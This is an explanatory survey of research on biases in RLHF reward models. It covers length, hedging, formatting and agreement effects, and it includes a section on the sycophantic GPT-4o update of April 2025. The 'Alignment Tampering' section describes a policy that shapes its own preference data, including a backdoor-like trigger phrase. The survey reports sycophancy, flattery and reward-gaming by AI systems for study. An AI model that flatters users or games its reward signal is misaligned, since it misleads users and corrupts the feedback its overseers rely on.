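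Suppose that a reward model has only two activations, one for hedging and one for correctness, and that reward = −2 × hedging + correctness. Removing the hedging direction would have this effect:

| Response | Activations (hedging, correctness) | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and direct | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Correct and hedged | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong and direct | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

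The hedged correct answer now scores higher than the wrong one. But the correction would fail if the first activation also carried information about correctness, because the formula would delete that information too.

The method worked best on hedging, where it reduced the average penalty from 22.6 points to within 4 points of zero for every reward model. For length, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on expanded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, roughly chance level. Position effects shrank substantially in DeBERTa and less consistently in the others.

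Skywork-Llama-8B, the benchmark leader, gained less from the correction. Its accuracy on expanded solutions rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, an increase that could be due to chance, and the correction barely changed its position bias in multiple-choice questions. When the options appeared in a sentence, its gap on maths questions fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

These corrections reduce general accuracy only slightly. When Fein and colleagues combined the corrections for length, position and uncertainty, the five models' average on the RewardBench 2 benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

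The results for confidence labels show that removing too much can do harm. With α = 1, the correlation between preferred confidence and success rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where the direction evidently carried useful information about which answers were right. With α = 0.5, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

Fein and colleagues also tried the length correction in best-of-64 selection. On maths questions, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four reward models changed by more than 0.2 points, probably because length already had little influence on their choices among these responses.

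### Which biases resist the correction?

Removing a direction for agreement reduced helpful agreement, and it did not always reduce harmful agreement. On BigBench, a varied collection of tasks, Skywork-Llama-8B then abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one 17.7% of the time, down from 30.5%. But when its own first choice was wrong, it accepted a correct suggestion 16.0% of the time, down from 35.9%. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse in both respects. It gave up right answers 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and accepted correct suggestions 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

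The researchers call the length, uncertainty and position biases "low-complexity" because removing a few directions gives a useful correction. They call the agreement and model-style biases "high-complexity" because the unwanted signal is mixed with useful ones.

As a further check, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell two kinds of response apart from the reward model's activations, then removed the direction it had found and trained another. The table gives the range of results across the five reward models, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance:

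| What the classifier had to detect | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a right or a wrong user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Uncertainty fits the low-complexity description well because one direction held nearly all the information that a linear classifier could use. In most of the models, the classifier could barely distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, which helps explain why the correction reduced both kinds of agreement.

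The division is less clear for style. As with position, separation was modest in some models and mostly disappeared after one removal. Calling style "high-complexity" would be better supported if an attempt to correct it had failed, as happened with agreement.

### Formatting can still decide close comparisons

Fein and colleagues did not test formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* did so for models that were current in 2024, using 200 counterfactual pairs for each pattern, made by removing it from responses that had it. An indifferent model should prefer the formatted version about half the time. These are the results for three reward models:

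| Reward model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |

All three models scored responses higher for bold text and lower for exclamation marks, so "format bias" isn't a general preference for decorated text. A developer would need to measure each pattern separately.

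For newer models, the best evidence comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle differences in content. In its easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate presentation, and in its hard comparisons the incorrect one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results for several leading models, and Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, add INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which led the original RewardBench in December 2025:

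| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 42.1% | 46.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8% | 52.4% | 40.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, 40M version | 97.6% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

The last model uses a larger set of 40 million preference pairs. The latest models are much less sensitive to presentation than earlier leaders, though the smaller Skywork-V2 models still lose a lot of accuracy.

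This weakness can go undetected on an easier benchmark. Shinoda and colleagues found that INF-ORM was correct on RewardBench 96.7% of the time when the better response was longer and 95.7% when it was shorter. Its 40-point gap on RM-Bench probably appears because the responses there differ so little in content that presentation can determine which one scores higher.

Formatting may also be a fairly simple signal. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses with and without Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. Suppressing ten internal features associated with Markdown in six reward models, including AllenAI-Llama-8B, raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points. Most of the candidate features came from the second to fourth layers, although the search covered only the first ten layers.

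### Identity statements and stereotypes

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder cue, a short statement such as "I am a woman." added to the start of an otherwise unchanged response. They trained their own reward models, so the results show what can happen with public data but not how current leading models behave.

One of these models learned preferences from upvotes on a Reddit legal advice forum. It preferred an answer that began "I am a woman." to the same answer without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and to the same answer beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, from 79%.

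The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, whose responses are machine-written, generally preferred responses without a prefix. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by adding three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen prefixes and the original label. The prefixes then had much less effect on accuracy, and performance on ordinary pairs hardly changed.

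*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, including INF-ORM and an earlier Skywork model. In one test, the models scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. The Skywork model chose the stereotypical one in about 64% of the pairs about gender but only 43% of those about race. These preferences largely cancelled out, so its overall rate of about 51% looks neutral.

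Another test changed only the gendered words in a sentence about someone's occupation. The Skywork model preferred the male version about 73% of the time, but this fell to about 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion. A single test can miss a model's gender bias. ArmoRM showed almost no preference in this test, but in the first test it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that the researchers examined closely.

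### Have auditors tested the current leaders?

Several groups have examined the Skywork-V2 series, including Fein and colleagues in their audit. Wang and colleagues' automated search found preferences for redundant spacing and invented details. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven reward models for twelve biases, including preferences for citations, assertive wording and emotional tone. To avoid mistaking ordinary errors for biases, they counted only comparisons that a model had judged correctly before they added the irrelevant feature. They found significant biases across these models and eleven language models acting as judges, but susceptibility varied widely between models.

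These audits don't cover every leading model or every bias. Fein and colleagues tested the standard version of Skywork-Llama-8B, but not the 40M version, which does better on RM-Bench. Ghazaryan and Dönmez audited INF-ORM for social biases and moral judgement. They did not test for hedging or agreement with a mistaken user.

A model's benchmark rank can't replace tests for specific biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 24 models and found that those with higher RewardBench scores tended to judge safety and ethics more accurately and to show less preference for racial and religious stereotypes. But the scores had almost no correlation with the size of a model's preference for male or female wording (rank correlation −0.09).

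## How do raters' preferences become biases in a reward model?

Audits of finished reward models can show that a bias exists, but not where it came from. The most direct source is bias in the raters' own choices. Researchers have looked for this in existing preference data, most closely at whether raters favor longer responses and responses that agree with the user.

### Do raters choose answers that agree with the user?

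Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A feature φ was +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

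P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

If p is the probability that raters choose A, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). Each weight α is how much one feature shifts the log-odds when the two responses are equal on the other 22.

The regression predicted 71.3% of a held-out set of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points (from 50% to 56%, a weight of 0.24). Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features when the researchers varied the analysis, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

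Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and this analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did so for HH-RLHF and two other datasets. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and graded how far each response endorsed it, on a seven-step scale. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable:

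| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable response, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

The later study therefore confirms the direction of the 2023 result. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found small differences in the same direction in four datasets. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret the result differently. They argue that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, so the data don't support the simple explanation that raters reward flattery.

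Their own figures support this better for some datasets than for others. The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

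In Chatbot Arena, raters' preference for agreeable answers was strongest for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where a developer would least want it. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and instructions to raters, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. It does show that the bias can't be attributed to human preferences in general.

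Even a dataset in which most agreement is deserved could bias a reward model. If raters reward agreement mainly because users are usually right, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train reward models on the data to test it.

### Do raters choose longer answers?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how often one could predict the preferred response by always picking the longer one. They used three datasets and trained a reward model on each. The correlations are between reward and length, among eight responses to the same prompt:

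| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Only WebGPT records direct human comparisons, and its labels have the weakest bias toward longer responses. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one under a prompt designed to produce good answers and the other under a prompt designed to produce bad ones. The good answers tended to be longer, so the labels favor length even though no person chose the longer answers.

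In the WebGPT row, the data show only a slight preference for length, yet the reward model has the strongest correlation with it. This can happen because correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes with length, not how much length raises the reward. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus for length would have a correlation close to 1. The WebGPT model was fairly close to this, since its accuracy was only about 6 points higher than that of always picking the longer answer.

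Singhal and colleagues found further signs of this when they tracked individual pairs through training. On most pairs, the reward model never scored one response much above the other. When it did, it mostly favored the longer response, even on the pairs it got wrong. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, dominates what the model learns. When they balanced the lengths in WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, to 52.6%. In RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, so long answers winning more often in the data can't be the whole cause.

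It now seems doubtful that people generally prefer longer answers, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters usually preferred answers without the extra words. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) reexamined HH-RLHF and found that length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each had a weak effect alone, but that their interactions influenced what reward models learned. The value of extra length may depend on what else a response contains, which a single win rate for longer answers can't show.

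### What would a reward model learn from unlimited data?

Shapira and colleagues work out how bias in raters' choices affects the learned reward. They assume that the reward model learns from the exact probability of every preference and can give any response any score. These assumptions rule out sampling error and limited model capacity as sources of bias, so any bias comes from the raters.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some of the base policy's responses agree with the user and others correct the mistake. A mixed pair contains one response of each kind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer the agreeing response with probability p, its score must be log(p / (1 − p)) higher than that of the correction. A perfectly fitted reward model reproduces this difference for every pair, provided that the raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model in the first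 place. Averaging over mixed pairs then gives the reward gap:

reward gap = average over mixed pairs of log(p / (1 − p))

Theorem 4 of the paper states that the two sides have the same sign, and its proof shows that they are equal. Comparing two agreeing responses can determine which of them should score higher, but only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing response with a correction, can raise agreeing responses as a group above corrections.

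If raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Collecting more labels from the same raters won't shrink the gap, because a reward model with a smaller gap would predict their choices less accurately. If the preference were equally strong in every pair, the 58.8% win rate in HH-RLHF would correspond to a gap of roughly 0.35, and the 52.5% in Community Alignment to about 0.10.

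A reward model can learn to reward agreement with the user even if the prompts in its dataset are evenly divided between opposing opinions. Raters who favour answers that match the user's beliefs will prefer one answer when the user calls climate change a hoax and the opposite answer when the user calls it an emergency.

However, a positive gap doesn't prove that raters value agreement for its own sake. As in the earlier example of lists, the preferred responses might be better in other ways, and counterfactual pairs can test whether they are.

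### Why is a majority of wins not enough?

It's tempting to conclude that the reward gap must be positive whenever agreeing responses win most of their comparisons. This is wrong, because the gap depends on the average of the log-odds, and log-odds become very large when one side almost always wins. In this invented example, one agreeing response in ten endorses something so plainly false that raters almost never choose it:

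| Agreeing responses | Share | Wins against a correction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 0.405 |
| Plainly false | 10% | 1% | −4.595 |
| Average | | 54.1% | −0.095 |

Agreeing responses win 54.1% of mixed comparisons but score 0.095 points lower on average. The plainly false ones need very low scores because they lose 99% of the time, and those scores outweigh the small advantage of the ordinary ones in the average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible however close the overall win rate is to 100%.

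This makes the gap hard to estimate from labels. If the plainly false responses won 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the overall win rate would only fall from 54.1% to 54.0%, but the average log-odds would fall from −0.095 to −0.33. Telling 1% from 0.1% takes thousands of comparisons. Even though the average is negative, an ordinary response in this example still scores 0.405 points above a correction.

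### What if the reward model can't fit the raters' choices?

Real preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the reward model can only approximate the raters' preferences. Across pairs of one agreeing response and one correction, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing responses about 0.07 points lower than corrections. Such cycles can arise when groups of raters with different priorities contribute to the same dataset.

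Theorem 5 limits how far such a compromise can move the gap. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities on those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With a uniform 60% preference for agreement and δ = 0.2, the gap must be positive if the average error is below 0.405 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 6.5 percentage points. With δ = 0.05, the limit falls to about 1.9 points, because a small error in probability near 0% or 100% is a large error in log-odds. If the error exceeds the limit, the theorem does not determine the gap's sign.

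The researchers measured how common positive gaps are, using factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

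The reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The figure also depends on how the researchers obtained the responses, since they instructed the language model to agree or disagree instead of using its unprompted responses. They didn't collect human preferences on the same pairs, so the experiment shows that the reward gaps exist but not whether raters' log-odds predict them.

### Why would raters favour agreement?

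A rater may choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because it seems kinder, even if the rater doesn't share the belief. Correcting someone can feel rude, and a rater told to choose the more "helpful" response can take tact into account. The rater may also hold the same mistaken belief, in which case the answer that agrees with the user looks correct.

If shared beliefs matter much, the tilt should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, since they are sure to share the views they just expressed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by other people. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and their strong preference for agreement on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. This is weak support, though, because the datasets differ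 in so many other ways. A fair test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who didn't.

Independent raters can also choose a sycophantic answer because it convinces them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd-workers two responses to each, one that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it persuasively. The researchers generated 4,096 candidates for the second kind and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. The crowd-workers were judging responses to other users, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Replacing prompt authors with independent raters would therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy on subjects where the raters can't tell who is right.

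When the rater is a language model, its instructions can introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model against a judge that used these rubrics. On average, the model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% after training with rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they expected these values to encourage agreement. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. A well-meant rubric can therefore cause this bias, but the study doesn't establish how often that happens.

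### Can a rater's state affect the reward?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' choices may depend on their condition at the time, as well as on what they believe or are told to value. Someone who has spent weeks labelling distressing material might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, whether or not those answers agree with the user's beliefs. This differs from the better-studied influence of a rater's background, because the same person would judge the same pair of answers differently under different working conditions.

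Such changes matter only if they don't cancel out. Suppose that rested raters are evenly divided between a comforting answer and a more measured one. If strain raised the preference for the comforting answer to 70% in half of the labels, and other pressures lowered it to 30% in the other half, the pooled preference would still be 50%. The changes would act as noise, which more labels would average out. But if half of the labels came from rested raters at 50% and half from strained raters at 70%, the pooled preference would be 60%. A reward model would learn the same gap of 0.405 as before, and collecting more labels in the same way would not remove it.

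The problem would be harder to notice if a whole team worked under the same strain, because its members may agree with one another, and a quality check that looks for disagreement would then miss it. Their labels would also contain less information than the same number of independent labels.

This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measurements of it in preference data, and they note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference ranking. Public datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had seen before. Companies that hold such records could test the idea cheaply by giving the same raters some pairs both early and late in a demanding assignment.

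### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

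According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and it also changed memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

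Adding a signal can have this effect even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing response 0.3 points below a correction, while user ratings score it 0.9 points above. Training on the primary signal alone discourages agreement. If user ratings get 30% of the weight, the combined difference becomes 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.9, or +0.06, so training now encourages agreement. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.

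OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same standard as the new reward signal, whether users liked the response at the time, and if that standard favoured agreement, both the trial and the signal would too.

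The episode is the clearest public case of user feedback apparently shifting a deployed model's reward, but the evidence for the cause is limited. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, said that each of several changes may have contributed, and published no experiment that removed only the ratings signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials look good.

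## Can a reward model acquire a bias that its raters do not hold?

Shapira and colleagues trace every bias to the raters, but only because they assume an idealised reward model. A real reward model learns from a limited set of pairs, in which the better answers may share features that no rater cares about. It also starts out as a language model with tendencies of its own. Either can give it a preference that its raters lack.

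### How training divides the credit

Suppose that each response has two features, quality and a friendly greeting, and that each feature is either 0 or 1. The reward model scores a response like this:

reward = a × quality + b × greeting

The raters care only about quality. But in every training pair, the chosen response has both features and the rejected response has neither, so the scores always differ by a + b and the loss is −log σ(a + b). Any two weights with the same sum fit the data equally well:

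| a (quality) | b (greeting) | Loss | Score of a good answer without a greeting | Score of a bad answer with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 4 |

The data don't determine which row is right, so the outcome depends on the training method. Gradient descent, the standard method, moves each weight in proportion to how quickly the loss falls as that weight rises. Here the loss falls equally quickly for both weights, so if they start at 0, they rise together until both reach 2. The reward model then ranks every training pair correctly, but it gives the same score to a good answer without a greeting and a bad answer with one.

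The credit splits equally only if the two features are equally prominent. If the language model's internal state represents a greeting with a value of 2 instead of 1, the greeting's weight grows twice as fast as the weight on quality, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the score. The greeting then accounts for four-fifths of the difference in score. A superficial feature that is easy to detect can therefore gain more credit than quality.

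The starting weights matter too. In the original example, both weights always change by the same amount, so training never changes the difference between them. A reward model that starts with a = 0 and b = 1 reaches a = 1.5 and b = 2.5 and still favours the greeting.

### Pairs that separate the two features

If we add a pair in which the good answer has no greeting and the bad answer has one, their scores differ by a − b, so at a = b = 2 the model gives the right choice a probability of only 50%. A pair shifts the weights in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice, which is 0.5 for this pair and 0.018 for an ordinary one. The new pair therefore shifts the weights about 28 times as much, raising a and lowering b.

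A tie also separates the features. In a tie, two responses are equally good but only one has a greeting, and a coin flip decides which to mark as chosen. Quality cancels out, and the average loss is lowest when b = 0. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding ties reduces the weight on irrelevant features without weakening the weight on relevant ones. The proof covers models whose scores are weighted sums of features, as in this example, and assumes that score differences are small.

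Ties also help in real language models. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a small Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and some random noise, but seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were correlated with the better hotel. Among the test hotels, that correlation was reversed. With 500 randomly selected ties in the training data, the model chose correctly 74.6% of the time. With the 500 ties on which the model's scores differed most, accuracy was 92.1%. The selection matters because training on a tie that the model already scores equally corrects little.

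In a second task, the safer of two responses was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. When the researchers reversed the emoji pattern, accuracy was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones. In both tasks, the researchers knew how to build the ties because they had planted the irrelevant features themselves, whereas ordinary preference data don't come with a list of such features.

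### Would more preference data help?

Including some separating pairs in the dataset can, in principle, determine the greeting's weight, while a million more pairs like the original ones would not. If raters choose the better response 80% of the time whether or not it has a greeting, the ordinary pairs require a + b = 1.39 and the separating pairs require a − b = 1.39. The only solution is a = 1.39 and b = 0.

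Moya and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Their main theorem is that, however large the dataset, an irrelevant feature generally keeps some weight if chosen responses contain more of it on average or if it tends to accompany quality. The first training step raises the feature's weight in proportion to how much more common it is in chosen responses.

The word "generally" matters because the equation behind the theorem subtracts one of these two effects from the other, and they can cancel. They cancel exactly, leaving the irrelevant feature with no weight, if the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, depend on quality alone, and involve only small differences in score. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about reward models that can't fit the raters' choices exactly.

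Real reward models probably can't judge quality perfectly, because a mistake in the middle of a proof is much harder to detect than a greeting. Suppose that a reward model gets only a noisy signal of quality, and that when just one response has a greeting, that response is the better one 80% of the time. The greeting is then useful evidence about which response the raters chose. If the noise is unrelated to greetings, the model that best predicts the raters' choices adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, for a greeting. More data would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove it. Something similar may help explain why the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to favour superficial attributes that people mildly disfavoured.

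Older evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the researchers computed the preferences from the true reward, so the labels contained no rater bias. The learned rewards still predicted new preferences well while giving weight to the wrong features. Policies trained on them performed poorly, yet the reward models scored those policies above an expert policy. One learned reward encouraged a robot to move into, past and behind a person's head. Larger datasets did not solve the problem.

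*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, an open language model, became sycophantic when trained with DPO on preference pairs, even though the data were neutral. The effect depended on which language models had written the responses. Six other methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 examples that the researchers had linked to sycophancy had only a weak effect, although the same technique worked for other behaviours. Examples throughout the dataset may each contribute a little to the tendency. These methods don't use a separate reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence of what one would learn.

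### When the better answers mention "AI"

The most thorough experiment on this question recreates the greeting problem in a language model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a policy whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword, then put it through ordinary RLHF. The title refers to the policy's influence on its own training data, since it writes the responses that raters compare. A policy can have this influence without intending to.

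In the simplest version of the experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on equal numbers of two kinds of answers. One kind was accurate and safe, and mentioned "AI" in nearly every sentence whatever the topic. The other never mentioned AI and told the user to do something harmful. After fine-tuning, the model mentioned AI in about half of its responses.

The researchers then followed the usual procedure. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst of the four formed a preference pair, and a reward model learned from these pairs. The table shows what happened when this reward model selected responses by best-of-N. The last column gives the result if a response that mentioned AI had won whenever one was available, assuming that every sample had the same 45.4% chance of mentioning it:

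| N | Selected responses that mention AI | If such a response always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | Almost 100% |

Selection therefore favoured the keyword almost as strongly as it could have.

### The judge and the reward model disagreed

Hahm and colleagues examined the preference data most closely in another version of the experiment, which imitated a hidden backdoor. There the policy learned to link the keyword with quality mainly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you", as about 20% of HH-RLHF prompts do. The researchers collected labels from GPT-4.1 on 5,120 prompts. They also asked 20 crowd-workers to pick the best and worst of four responses to 50 prompts each. Both sets of labels strongly favoured the keyword:

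| Which response mentions AI? | GPT-4.1's pairs | Crowd-workers' pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

Almost no pairs could have taught the reward model to ignore the keyword. When only one of GPT-4.1's two responses mentioned AI, that response was chosen more than 99% of the time.

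The reward model acquired a preference opposite to that of GPT-4.1, whose labels it was trained on. When two responses had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. On 1,000 matched pairs, the reward model scored the version with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time, and the DPO policy, treated as its own reward model, did so 74.4% of the time.

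The crowd-workers' choices confirm that people would have produced similarly lopsided data. They do not show that the workers disliked the keyword, because the workers did not judge matched pairs.

### Where did the amplification come from?

Training then raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19.4% to about 100%, both with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%, and a repeat with a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B raised it from 24.4% to 78.2%. Response quality, as judged by GPT-4.1, also improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded. The PPO run had a very weak KL penalty, equivalent to an optimisation strength of β = 1,000, and a stronger penalty might have stopped the rise earlier.

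The reward model's new bias seems to explain only part of this. On the matched pairs, responses with the keyword averaged 5.84 and those without it 5.23, a bias strength of 0.61. Among the responses that the policy wrote for best-of-N, those with the keyword averaged 6.57 and those without it −1.91. Most of that 8.48 gap presumably reflects the difference in quality, so best-of-N would have favoured responses with the keyword even if the reward model had no bias toward it.

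Hahm and colleagues tested this directly with four public reward models that had never seen the policy's data:

| Reward model | Matched pairs in which it favours the keyword | Average reward of sampled responses with the keyword | Average reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

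All four reward models penalised the keyword, but with each of them it became more common as N grew. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the keyword lowered a response's score by about 4.5 points on the matched pairs, but the policy's responses with the keyword still scored 31 points higher than its other responses. The reward models correctly reward better answers, and the policy's better answers happen to contain the keyword. The models are not biased towards the keyword in the usual sense, so auditing the reward model alone would not reveal this problem.

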